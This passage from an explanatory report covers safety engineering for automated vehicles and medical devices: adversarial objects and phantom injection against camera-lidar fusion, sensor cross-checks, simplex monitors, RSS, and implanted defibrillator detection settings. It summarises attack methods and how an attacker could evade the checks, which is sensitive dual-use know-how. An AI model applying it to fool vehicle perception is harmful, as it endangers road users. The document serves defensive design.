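They started with a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and calculated how a camera and a lidar would record it. They then used gradients to move points on the model's surface in the directions that made detection less likely. One step in the lidar software sorts points into cells. A point is either in a cell or not, so this step has no gradient, and the team replaced it with a smooth approximation. The finished cone looked slightly worn or broken.

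In simulated images and lidar scans based on 100 real driving scenes per object, the shapes escaped detection more than 91% of the time. Shapes made for one fusion program also worked on others about 75% of the time, so an attacker could do a lot of damage by designing shapes against a similar program, without extracting the target's own.

The physical tests were more limited. A lidar mounted on a real vehicle failed to detect the team's 3D-printed object in 107 of 108 frames. The team tested the camera and lidar together only in a miniature set-up, where both missed the object at 85 to 90% of 20 positions. In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo, an open-source self-driving system, hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. This is good evidence that one object can defeat both sensors, but the team did not drive a full-size car at it with the complete system running.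 They also did not attack radar, so a car with radar-based AEB might still brake, although a small plastic cone reflects radio waves weakly.

Radar may also be vulnerable. Khan, Islam and Hasan describe work by a team led by Zhu in which objects wrapped in metal foil interfered with camera, lidar and radar simultaneously. Such an attack also defeats two-out-of-three voting.

To provoke a false action, an attacker must make the sensors detect the same nonexistent object. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) proposes doing this with two devices. An infrared projector puts a picture of a car or pedestrian where the camera will record it, and a second device sends the lidar false reflections from the same spot. The attacker does not need the model's weights but must estimate how the camera and lidar are positioned relative to each other.

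They simulated the result by copying cars and pedestrians from some recorded scenes into others, in both the images and the lidar data, 20 to 40 m ahead of the car. The detection software accepted 342 of the 400 phantoms (85.5%), including 88% of the cars and 83% of the pedestrians. The average confidence was 0.75 for cars and 0.56 for pedestrians, not far above the 0.5 needed for a detection. The software was built around PointPillars, a network originally designed for lidar alone, so the detections may have depended mostly on the lidar points.

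The simulation shows what the software would do if the attacker got perfect data into both sensors. Getting that data into real sensors would be much harder. Khan and Hasan, in an earlier review with Islam, note that car cameras have filters against infrared light and that sunlight weakens a projected image. The attacker's timing would also have to be precise, because an error of 7 billionths of a second moves a false lidar reflection by about a metre. The camera and lidar signals also have to arrive within 10 to 50 ms of each other, and a car at 100 km/h moves up to 1.4 m in that time. Nobody has shown this attack on a moving car, so the altered cone is the more realistic threat for now. It needs no timing and works on both sensors because it is a real object.

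### Checking the sensors against each other

A system can do more with two sensors than count their votes. It can compare the details of what they report. Zhou, Wu and colleagues suggest measuring how far the camera's distance estimate *d*_c differs from the radar's, *d*_r, relative to the uncertainty of each:

|*d*_c − *d*_r| / (*σ*_c + *σ*_r).

Two sensors can be compared by dividing the difference between their readings by the sum of their uncertainties. If the camera gives 42 m with an uncertainty of 4 m, and the radar gives 40 m with an uncertainty of 0.5 m, the result is about 0.4, which is an ordinary discrepancy. If the camera gives 60 m with the same uncertainty, the result is about 4.4, and one of the sensors is probably wrong.

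Speed allows a similar check. An object's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so dividing the width by its growth rate gives the time to collision, even if the camera cannot measure the distance. This time should match the radar's estimate. When a car at 80 km/h is 40 m from a stopped van, the van's image should grow by about 6% in the next tenth of a second. A projected picture that stays the same size would fail this check, so the attacker would have to enlarge it at the right rate.

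Disagreement between sensors does not show which one is wrong. To find out, Zhou, Wu and colleagues suggest predicting the current scene from earlier frames and the car's own movement. If the radar matched the prediction and the camera didn't, the system would give the camera less weight or, in severe cases, stop using it. They have not tested these design ideas.

An attacker with a copy of the software could work around several of these checks. The distance check divides by the uncertainty, so an input that raises the camera model's uncertainty also hides the conflict. In the example above, raising it from 4 m to 20 m lowers the result from 4.4 to about 1. A prediction based on earlier frames may follow a false measurement that drifts slowly enough. If the system drops sensors that look unreliable, the attacker can try to make it drop the accurate one. A check based on physics, such as the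 growth of the image, is harder to evade because the attacker has to produce the right signals on the road, not just a particular number inside the model. None of these checks would catch the altered cone, because neither sensor detects it.

### Detecting a blinded camera

A car with only cameras has no other kind of sensor to check them against, so it has to detect from the images alone when they are no longer reliable. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, before many of the complaints about sudden slowdowns. It introduced software that is supposed to detect when visibility is too poor and alert the driver.

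In March 2026, NHTSA opened a detailed investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Tesla system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2026). The investigation covers about 3.2 million vehicles. NHTSA counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust, and is analysing six more recent incidents that may be related. In the crashes it reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed further crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

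Tesla has updated the software. It began work on the update in June 2024, one day after reporting the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. NHTSA reports that, by Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. The real number of crashes may be higher, because limitations in Tesla's data kept the company from identifying them consistently.

Glare that hides a car from the camera can lead to a common-cause failure, in which the detector misses the car and the software that monitors the detector misses the error. With a radar, an echo from a vehicle that the camera does not show would be a sign of trouble. Radar still might not have prevented these crashes, because the fusion software might have discarded the echo, as the research detectors tend to do.

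In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a July letter to Tesla, NHTSA asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers relevant to the limits of relying on cameras alone. It also asks how much time passes between visibility becoming poor, the software recognising this, the driver getting an alert and FSD switching off. Other questions cover a 2024 update that changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether changes meant to reduce false braking in poor visibility caused FSD to miss more real obstacles. NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September 2026 to provide several answers, including those on the radar document and the false-braking changes, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026).

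The time that NHTSA asks about determines how fast such a car can safely go. If the cameras can detect a stopped vehicle only from a distance *D*, and braking at deceleration *a* starts after a delay *T*, the car can stop in time only if its speed is at most

*a* × (√(*T*² + 2*D*/*a*) − *T*).

Suppose dust reduces *D* to 40 m and the brakes can manage 8 m/s². If the car brakes by itself after 0.3 seconds, it can stop within that distance from up to 83 km/h. If it depends on a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react, the limit is 58 km/h. A system that recognises poor visibility early can slow the car to the applicable limit, but an alert just before the crash comes too late for the car or the driver to use.

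### When the sensors still disagree

In an emergency, the car may have to act before it can work out which sensor is right. It can warn the driver at once, since a false warning does little harm, but if a collision is 1.8 seconds away, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has only 0.3 seconds left. The car can also brake in stages, lightly when one sensor detects an obstacle and fully once another confirms it.

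Suppose a car is travelling at 80 km/h when its radar reports a stopped vehicle 38.3 m ahead, and the camera confirms it half a second later. If the car brakes at 2.5 m/s² during that half second and at 8 m/s² afterwards, it stops just short of the vehicle. If it waits for the camera before braking, it hits the vehicle at about 28 km/h. If the radar was wrong and the car releases the brakes after half a second, it loses only 4.5 km/h, and a following driver who reacts after 1.5 seconds gets about 1.9 m closer.

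This arrangement limits what an attacker can make the car do by fooling one sensor, provided the maker also caps how long the light braking lasts. It protects much less against an attacker who hides a real obstacle. If the camera never confirms the stopped vehicle, the car keeps braking lightly and hits it at about 63 km/h.

The maker could let the radar trigger full braking by itself whenever the car detects that the camera is blinded. To cause a false stop, an attacker would then have to dazzle the camera and send the radar a false echo at the same time, which takes more equipment than either attack alone. But when low sun has already blinded the camera, the false echo would be enough.

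## Independent safety rules around a learned model

A model with accurate sensor data can still make a bad decision. Engineers can guard against this with a simple rule outside the model that checks each decision before the machine carries it out.

Sorting a list shows the principle. A fast but untested program sorts the list, and a short check confirms that the result is in order and that nothing is missing. If the check fails, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the list again. The final list is always right, however bad the fast program is. A car can't undo a crash, so its safety rule has to predict where each command would lead before the car carries it out.

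### The simplex architecture

The *simplex architecture* applies this principle to machines that move. A capable but unproven controller runs the machine as long as a simple, proven fallback could still keep it safe. A monitor tests each command and switches to the fallback before the machine reaches a state in which the fallback couldn't keep it safe.

*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates the Simplex design to about 20 years earlier. The best-known description of the design is Lui Sha's 2001 paper, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms to get the safety of one and the features of the other. Engineers now use the broader term *run-time assurance* for systems that check an unproven controller, such as a neural network or a human pilot, while it operates.

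The monitor has to do more than check that nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but it can no longer stop. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, with braking at *a* after a delay *T*, the gap *d* is safe if

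*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*a*) + *vT*.

At each step, the monitor calculates the gap and speed that the model's command would produce one step later. If they satisfy the condition, the command goes through; otherwise, the fallback brakes.

Suppose the car is travelling at 80 km/h, 40 m from the obstacle. It can brake at 8 m/s² after a 0.3-second delay, and the monitor checks every tenth of a second. If the model commands the car to hold its speed, the gap after one step will be 37.8 m and the car will need 37.5 m to stop, so the monitor allows the command. If the model commands it to accelerate at 3 m/s², the gap will still be 37.8 m, but the faster car will need 38.5 m, so the fallback brakes immediately.

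The monitor needs only the command, so it works without access to the model's weights. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the maker therefore doesn't have to verify the monitor again when the model changes. After a leak, the maker can also replace the model quickly without weakening the guarantee.

Working out the safe region is the difficult part. If the engineers' estimate is too small, the fallback takes over unnecessarily, which in a car means false braking. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes the trade-off. Calculating the region in advance saves computing time but tends to give a more cautious estimate, while calculating it as the machine moves may take too long. Some designs use a stored safe manoeuvre if the calculation doesn't finish.

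The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the model. If it returns control as soon as the state looks safe, the machine may switch repeatedly between controllers. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the fallback to stay in control until the system has stabilised. Another approach avoids abrupt switching by changing the model's command only as much as safety requires, but Hobbs and colleagues note that it generally takes more computing power.

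*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) stresses that the guarantee also depends on the monitor and fallback running in every control cycle. If they share an operating system with the model, a crash of that system removes the protection.

### The safe following distance of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of driving rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The simplest rule sets the minimum distance between a car and the one in front. The distance must be long enough to prevent a collision even if the front car suddenly brakes as hard as one can reasonably expect and the rear car speeds up during its response time before braking.

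Let *v*_r and *v*_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* the response time, *a*_acc the rear car's highest acceleration during that time, *b*_r the braking it can guarantee afterwards, and *b*_f the hardest braking expected of the front car. The minimum safe gap is

*v*_r*ρ* + ½*a*_acc*ρ*² + (*v*_r + *ρa*_acc)²/(2*b*_r) − *v*_f²/(2*b*_f),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers while responding. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance.

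Suppose both cars are doing 100 km/h, with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *a*_acc = 2 m/s², *b*_r = 6 m/s² and *b*_f = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 14.1 m while responding and 69.0 m while braking, and the front car covers 48.2 m. The safe gap is therefore 34.9 m. It depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Assumption changed | Safe gap at 100 km/h |
|---|---|
| None | 35 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 45 m |
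| Rear car takes 1.5 s to respond | 75 m |
| Front car is already stationary | 83 m |

If the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must not accelerate by more than *a*_acc during the response time and must then brake at *b*_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. The rear car starts at a safe distance, and whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the required braking prevents a collision until the car is safe again or stationary. The argument then repeats. The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than *b*_f. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives formal proofs both for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars travelling towards each other.

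A checker can apply the rule with three measurements and four constants. If a driving model outputs a command to accelerate when the gap is 33 m, the checker blocks the command and brakes. The calculation takes about a dozen arithmetic operations, which even a very cheap chip can do in far less than a millisecond.

The rule works less well as a trigger for AEB in a car with a human driver. With the values above, it would brake for a stationary vehicle 83 m away, about 3 seconds before impact, when many drivers would still be planning to change lanes. It also allows unnecessary braking, because stopping for a nonexistent obstacle never causes a collision with the car in front. Under RSS, the driver behind is responsible for keeping a safe distance. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond would need 75 m by this calculation, but the median gap Mobileye reported corresponds to only 48 m.

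RSS handles close following better than a fixed limit on time to collision, because the fixed limit allows tiny gaps between cars at similar speeds. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (Elli and Weast, 2021) suggests a limit that varies with speed. With braking at 6 m/s² and no response delay, the limit would be 4 seconds when both cars are travelling at 86 km/h and 0.8 seconds when both are travelling at 18 km/h.

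The rule can also be used for testing, as Molin and colleagues (2023) did in *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving* with a simple simulated AEB system that braked at a fixed distance. They found two violations in 70 runs spread evenly over the possible settings, and 11 in 70 runs when a search program used each result to choose the next run. An attacker who uses results from a copy of the software to choose each new attempt has the same advantage over a maker that tests without such feedback.

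### A last-resort brake with its own lidar

Pan, Nenchev and colleagues gave an experimental self-driving vehicle a second braking system in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (November 2026). The system uses a low-mounted lidar at the front and a small separate computer that can apply the brakes. The main driving system sends this computer the planned path, and the computer sends back warnings and brake commands.

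The second system checks only the area the vehicle's body will sweep over within its stopping distance. It calculates this corridor by tracing all four corners along the planned path, since a vehicle sweeps a wider area in a tight turn than on a straight road. In simulations at up to 30 km/h, the team put a small cylinder at the corridor's outer edge, and the system always detected it in time to stop. A simpler four-sided zone also detected it every time, but so late that 36.1% of runs ended in a collision. A strip based only on the rear corners missed the cylinder in 57.7% of runs.

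The system decides whether to brake from fixed rules. It can brake for a newly detected object before it has a reliable estimate of the object's motion, if the object blocks the corridor in two successive scans or is already wide and close. Once it is tracking an object, it predicts whether the object will still be in the way when the vehicle arrives. It brakes if the last moment to do so has almost come in three successive scans. It can also combine partial evidence from position (*R*_p) and timing (*R*_t), each scored from 0 to 1:

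1 − (1 − *R*_p) × (1 − *R*_t).

Two scores of 0.7 give 0.91, just above the threshold of 0.89, and the system brakes if this persists for two scans.

The team tested these rules in two sets of 200,000 simulated encounters at 3 to 30 km/h. A vehicle ahead braked in one set, and a pedestrian-sized target crossed the path in the other. A collision counted as avoidable if braking at the earliest reasonable moment would have prevented it.

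| | Vehicle ahead brakes | Small target crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable collisions | 140,292 | 34,663 |
| Missed actions among them | 75 (0.05%) | 8,387 (24.2%) |
| Encounters with no collision even without braking | 18 | 71,497 |
| False actions among them | 4 (22%) | 799 (1.1%) |

The 22% is of little use because it comes from only 18 encounters, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 48%. The 1.1% for crossing targets is much more reliable, at least within the simulation, and means about one needless stop in 90 encounters. A shuttle that met ten such pedestrians a day would stop needlessly about once every nine days.

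The system missed almost a quarter of the avoidable collisions with crossing targets. Pan and colleagues accept this because they want few false stops and expect the main system to handle pedestrians who are visible for longer. In the other three quarters, the system issued a brake command, but many of these commands probably made the collision milder without preventing it. They came on average 0.35 seconds before the impact that would have happened without braking, and the simulated brakes took 0.2 seconds to start working.

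The simulation gave the rules noisy lists of objects instead of raw lidar data and included no attacks. It is therefore good evidence about the timing rules but not about how easily someone could fool the lidar.

### SMIRK and its check for unfamiliar images

A checker can also test whether an image is too unlike the training data for the model to be reliable. SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian-braking system that runs in a simulator, includes such a check (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, 2022). Its developers built SMIRK so that they could publish a complete *safety case*, the documented argument and evidence that a system is safe enough.

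When SMIRK's radar detects an object less than 4 seconds from collision, a learned detector looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second learned model, an *autoencoder*, checks whether the image resembles the training data. Autoencoders learn to compress and reconstruct familiar images, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image. Finally, fixed rules reject impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. The car brakes only if the combined confidence is high enough.

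Borg and colleagues limited the task to a car driving at up to 70 km/h on a rural road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Even for this narrow task, the safety case for the learned component required 34 pieces of documentation and evidence.

The examples of unfamiliar objects were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders. Borg and colleagues warn that simulated data particularly limits the value of these negative examples. Their safety case does not cover attacks, because ISO 21448 excludes them.

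An attacker who has extracted SMIRK would have both learned models and could use gradients to search for an image that the detector labels as a pedestrian and the autoencoder reconstructs well. The radar and the fixed rules would be harder to satisfy, because the attacker also needs an object at a believable position and speed. Suppressing braking may be easier, because an unfamiliar-looking image can be enough to prevent the car from braking for a real pedestrian.

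### Ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

Since 2014, the US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) as a last-moment check on fighter aircraft. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the system rolls it upright and pulls up at 5 g. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn and whose aircraft had dropped more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds.

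*Point of Recovery*, an Air Force article by Shapiro, lists the system's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots would switch off a dangerous or annoying system. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot expected pilots to turn it off after a single false pull-up. Pilots can interrupt a manoeuvre, and the system does not act if it detects a fault in equipment it depends on.

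To find out when intervention would annoy pilots, researchers in 1995 had them fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they felt they had to. The researchers concluded that pilots would not object if an automatic recovery system acted with less than 1.5 seconds left, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) has no such moment at high speed, because the car has to brake while the driver could still swerve.

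Shapiro reports that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) made 1,670 automatic recoveries on 103 test flights without a failure. Its task is easier than that of automatic emergency braking (AEB) in cars, because terrain doesn't move and an aircraft that pulls up needlessly rarely has another half a second behind it. Auto GCAS also locates terrain from a map, so a picture on a poster can't mislead it, although a false position could make it compare the aircraft's path with the wrong terrain.

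### When the checker receives the same false data

If a checker measures the scene correctly, it limits what an attacker can achieve through the model. The attacker may make the model output a command to accelerate into a queue of traffic, but the checker will brake instead. Reading the checker's code doesn't help the attacker, because the checker's guarantee covers every command the model could give.

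False measurements remove that guarantee. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a common simplex design in which the complex controller and the fallback receive the same sensor data. Suppose two cars are travelling 20 m apart at 100 km/h, and a crafted input makes the gap appear to be 40 m in the shared sensor data. RSS requires 35 m, so the checker accepts the gap. If the front car then brakes at 8 m/s² and the rear car responds with the timing and braking assumed above, they collide after 3 seconds at a relative speed of 36 km/h.

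Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat perception errors as a separate problem. Their proof covers driving decisions, and they rely on redundant sensors to limit how often the system misses objects or detects ones that aren't there. Hobbs and colleagues recommend checking that incoming data are within a reasonable range, which catches many broken sensors. A scene crafted to mislead the system can easily pass this check, because a false gap reading of 40 m is still a reasonable value.

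A separate sensor helps only with errors that the checker has authority to correct. Pan's system can brake when the main system misses an obstacle, but it can't stop the main system from braking unnecessarily. It also adds unnecessary braking of its own, which an attacker could try to trigger with false lidar reflections. A checker that can veto braking, as in sensor voting, can prevent unnecessary braking but can also block braking that is needed.

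Pan's system also depends on the main system for the planned path. If a crafted input leads the main system to plan a route through a parked car, the corridor follows that route, so the lidar can still detect the car. But an attacker who controls the main computer could send one path and drive another, so the second system would watch the wrong part of the road. A maker could guard against this by comparing the reported path with independent measurements of steering and speed.

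A cap on braking avoids these problems because it needs no picture of the scene, and dose limits in insulin systems partly do too.

### Certified robustness and the time budget

*Certified robustness* methods try to prove that small enough changes to an input cannot alter the model's answer. Such a proof holds even if the attacker has the model's weights. Hobbs and colleagues note that some researchers have produced neural controllers with safety proofs, but that these networks are often too complex for rigorous guarantees.

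One widely studied method, *randomised smoothing*, adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and at least a share *p* of all noisy copies would give that answer, no change smaller than

*σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squares over all the numbers in the image.

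The car can estimate *p* only from the copies it has time to process. If all *n* copies give the same answer, *p* is at least 0.001^(1/*n*) with 99.9% confidence. The table assumes that *σ* = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and, for illustration, that each copy takes 10 ms to process.

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Certified size of change | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Under 0.001 | 0.1 s |
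| 100 | 0.38 | 1 s |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 10 s |

With about 0.1 seconds for each decision, the car could process ten copies and would certify almost nothing. Hardware that processes many copies at once would be faster, but the maker would have to pay for far more computing power than detection alone needs.

Even the 1,000-copy certificate would offer little protection on the road. A change of size 0.62, spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, alters each number in the image by 0.16% of its range, which is less than half of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. Changing a single number from 0 to 1 is a change of size 1, so the certificate would not cover a sticker, a poster or a flashing light.

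Other methods calculate the range of possible outputs directly, layer by layer. The fastest need only a few times the computation of a normal run, which could fit the time budget. But the ranges tend to widen at each layer and become too loose to use in a large detector, unless the maker trains the model specially and accepts lower accuracy. Some certificates cover stickers, but they assume a maximum sticker size, which an attacker can exceed.

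Formal methods are more practical for the fallback, because engineers can do the slow calculations before the car is on the road. In *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning*, Fan, Qi and Mitra (2017) analysed two cars travelling at 108 km/h, 40 to 50 m apart, with the rear car reacting after 0.7 to 2.4 seconds. For each small range of gaps and reaction times, their software either proved that the cars would not collide or gave an upper limit on the impact speed. The limit was 63 km/h in one of the worst cases, with a gap of 40 to 41 m and a reaction time of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds. The results depend on how accurately the software estimated the cars' behaviour from simulations. A car could store these results in a table and look them up almost instantly, but it would still need the correct gap to find the right entry.

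## Staged treatment in implanted heart and brain devices

An implanted cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) has several seconds to act, and it uses them to repeat its checks and, where possible, try milder treatment before giving a shock. The device usually sits under the skin of the chest and senses the heart through a lead, an insulated wire that in most models runs through a vein into the heart.

An ICD treats two rhythms that start in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. In *ventricular tachycardia*, the ventricles beat too fast, usually in a regular rhythm. Some episodes cause no symptoms and end on their own, while others stop the heart from pumping enough blood. In *ventricular fibrillation*, the ventricles quiver instead of pumping. The patient faints within about ten seconds and dies within minutes unless a shock restores the rhythm. The device must distinguish both from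 fast rhythms that start higher in the heart and are mostly harmless, including the normal fast heartbeat of someone running upstairs.

### From fast heartbeats to a shock

The ICD measures the interval between beats. At *r* beats a minute the interval is 60,000/*r* milliseconds, so an interval of 320 ms means about 188 beats a minute. The doctor divides the range of fast rates into zones and gives each one its own waiting time and treatment.

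*Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* (Boersma, Amin and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard settings for Aurora, a Medtronic ICD whose lead lies under the breastbone. The table compares these with the settings in an Italian patient registry (*Clinical performance of subcutaneous vs. transvenous implantable defibrillator*) and a treatment trial (*Early substrate-based catheter ablation vs. antiarrhythmic drug therapy for ventricular tachyarrhythmias*).

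| Zone | Beats per minute | How long the rhythm must last | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora, fibrillation zone | 188 | 30 of 40 beats | Shock |
| Aurora, optional slower zone | 167 | 16 beats | Pacing |
| Registry, patients with no earlier dangerous rhythm | 250 | 30 beats | Shock |
| Registry, extra zone for patients who have had one | About 187 | 30 beats | Up to three rounds of pacing, then shocks |
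| Trial, tachycardia zone | 170 | 30 seconds | Pacing first |
| Trial, monitoring zone | 140–170 | 60 seconds | None |

Thirty beats take 9.6 seconds at 188 beats a minute and 6 seconds at 300, a plausible rate for fibrillation. The device waits this long so that a brief disturbance can pass, much as a car confirms an obstacle over several frames.

In the slower zones, the ICD also tests where the rhythm comes from. If it has a lead in the upper chambers, it can compare their rate with that of the ventricles. If the ventricles are beating faster, the rhythm almost certainly started there. The ICD can also check whether the rate jumped suddenly or climbed gradually, as it does in exercise, and whether the electrical shape of each beat matches a stored recording of the patient's normal beat. MicroPort's devices treat tachycardia only if every beat during the waiting period confirms the diagnosis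 (*Tachy Suspicion and Detection*, 2018). They skip these tests in the fastest zones (*ATP in the Fast VT Zone*, 2018), presumably because wrongly dismissing fibrillation could kill the patient.

If the rhythm is a regular tachycardia, the device can first try *antitachycardia pacing*, a short burst of weak pulses slightly faster than the heart's own rate. The pulses can break the electrical circuit that keeps the tachycardia going, and the patient may not feel them. *Ghost Talk* (Foo Kune, Backes and colleagues, 2013) puts the energy of a pacing pulse at around 10 millionths of a joule and that of a shock at around 25 joules, 2.5 million times as much. In the Aurora study, pacing ended 60 of 87 episodes. Pacing can also speed up the arrhythmia. Boersma and colleagues cite studies of ICDs with leads in the heart in which this happened 2 to 5% of the time.

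If pacing fails or the rhythm is too fast for it, the ICD prepares a shock. Delivering 25 joules in a hundredth of a second takes 2.5 kilowatts, far more than a small battery can supply, so the device first charges capacitors for several seconds. It keeps sensing the heart while they charge, and if the normal rhythm returns, it can cancel the shock and discharge the capacitors internally.

This second look adds no delay because the device has to charge anyway. If half of the self-limiting episodes still going at any moment end within the next ten seconds, 43% would stop during an eight-second charge, before the shock. In some models, doctors can turn the second look off by programming a "committed" shock, which the device delivers whether or not the rhythm has stopped. A patient in fibrillation gets the shock after about 15 seconds, including 6 seconds of counting and 8 of charging.

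### The MADIT-RIT trial

Doctors used to program ICDs to act much sooner because they assumed that any fast ventricular rhythm was an emergency. MADIT-RIT, a trial published in 2012, tested that assumption by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to three groups with different settings and following them for an average of 1.4 years. The patients had a high risk of dangerous arrhythmias but had not yet had one. "Inappropriate therapy" means a false action, either pacing or a shock.

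| Group | When treatment starts | Patients with inappropriate therapy | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | At 170 beats a minute after 2.5 s; at 200 after 1 s | 20% | 34 (6.6%) |
| High-rate | At 200 after 2.5 s | 4% | 16 (3.2%) |
| Delayed | At 170 after 60 s; at 200 after 12 s; at 250 after 2.5 s | 5% | 21 (4.3%) |

The high-rate settings cut the risk of inappropriate therapy by 79% and the risk of death by 55%, after accounting for the time each patient spent in the trial. The delayed settings cut the risk of death by an estimated 44%, but chance could explain that result because the 95% confidence interval ran from a 70% reduction to a 2% increase.

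The newer settings also reduced treatment for genuine ventricular tachycardia, with no apparent harm. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) interprets this as a sign that many slower tachycardias end on their own. Devices with the conventional settings had therefore been treating episodes that needed no treatment.

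The reason fewer patients died is less clear. A later analysis, *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator*, found that the risk of death was 2.6 times as high among patients who had received inappropriate therapy, and 6.3 times as high among those who had received an appropriate shock. Shocks may damage the heart, but a failing heart also causes more arrhythmias and more deaths. The American College of Cardiology suggested that pacing might be harmful too, and called the results hypothesis-generating.

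Other trials support the finding that waiting longer before treatment prevents needless shocks. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions?*, a review, describes PREPARE, in which less aggressive settings reduced the share of patients shocked in the first year from 17% to 9% without increasing fainting from arrhythmias. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* summarises ADVANCE III, in which waiting for 30 of 40 fast beats instead of 18 of 24 reduced inappropriate shocks, also without increasing such fainting. The evidence that longer waits prevent needless shocks is therefore much stronger than MADIT-RIT's evidence that they prevent deaths.

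The rule that a car should brake at the last moment works differently here, because a heart has no exact moment after which treatment is too late. By a common estimate, a person in cardiac arrest loses about 10 percentage points of their chance of survival with each minute before a shock, so waiting five more seconds lowers that chance by less than one point. The wait is worthwhile if many episodes end in those five seconds, but only if the device still recognises the rhythm afterwards.

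### Patients who need treatment sooner

Longer waits and higher thresholds can harm a patient whose heart pumps too little blood at a rate below the threshold. A device that acts only above 200 beats a minute doesn't treat a tachycardia of 190, even if the patient collapses. Doctors who choose such a setting expect a dangerous tachycardia to turn quickly into fibrillation, which the device would detect.

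Fibrillation can also escape detection, because its signals are weak and vary in size. In a simplified case, the heart produces 300 evenly spaced signals a minute. If the device misses every fifth signal, three quarters of the intervals it measures are 200 ms and the rest are 400 ms, which just meets a rule that requires 30 fast beats out of 40. If it misses every fourth signal, only two thirds of the intervals are short, and the count never reaches 30.

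*Failure to Treat Life-Threatening Ventricular Tachyarrhythmias in Contemporary Implantable Cardioverter–Defibrillators* (2017) describes ten patients whose ICDs were working normally but did not treat fibrillation in time, five of whom died of it. In some cases, features specific to one manufacturer interacted with the high thresholds that experts recommended for all brands. One such feature classified an episode as over too readily when a few beats looked slow. Fibrillation that went untreated despite recommended settings accounted for 11% of all deaths in the study period.

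*When ICDs Do Not Deliver* (Monkhouse and colleagues) reports a similar experience at Barts Heart Centre in London. In 2020, the centre checked 849 patients with high-rate, delayed settings and found no missed arrhythmias. It later found that six of the more than 4,000 patients in its care had died without the shocks they needed. It learned of these cases only because remote monitors happened to send data after the patients had died. Hospitals rarely read out an ICD after a death, and the ones they do read often already look suspicious, so nobody knows how often ICDs fail to act when they should.

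Published reports also make failures to treat more visible than the needless shocks that devices avoid. Stiles, Fauchier and colleagues (2020), in *2019 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS focused update to 2015 expert consensus statement*, point out that patients never learn of the needless shocks they were spared, while a device that fails to treat a deadly rhythm records the event in detail. They updated the recommended settings to make such failures less likely but kept the general approach, giving randomised trials and large registries more weight than individual cases. That weighting seems right for choosing default settings, but it does not justify failing to investigate the deaths.

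One remedy is for the device to also use a signal recorded across a wider area of the heart when the local one is too weak, as Abbott's VF Therapy Assurance does (Okubo, Matsuzaki and colleagues, 2024, *Utility of using far‑field R‑wave signals*). *A Case of VF Misclassification Corrected by VF Therapy Assurance* (Matsumoto, Shimeno and colleagues, 2026) describes a patient whose first shock failed. The algorithm detected that the fibrillation was continuing, and the device gave another shock in time to save the patient. This single case shows that the method can work, but not how often it is needed.

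### Inappropriate shocks today

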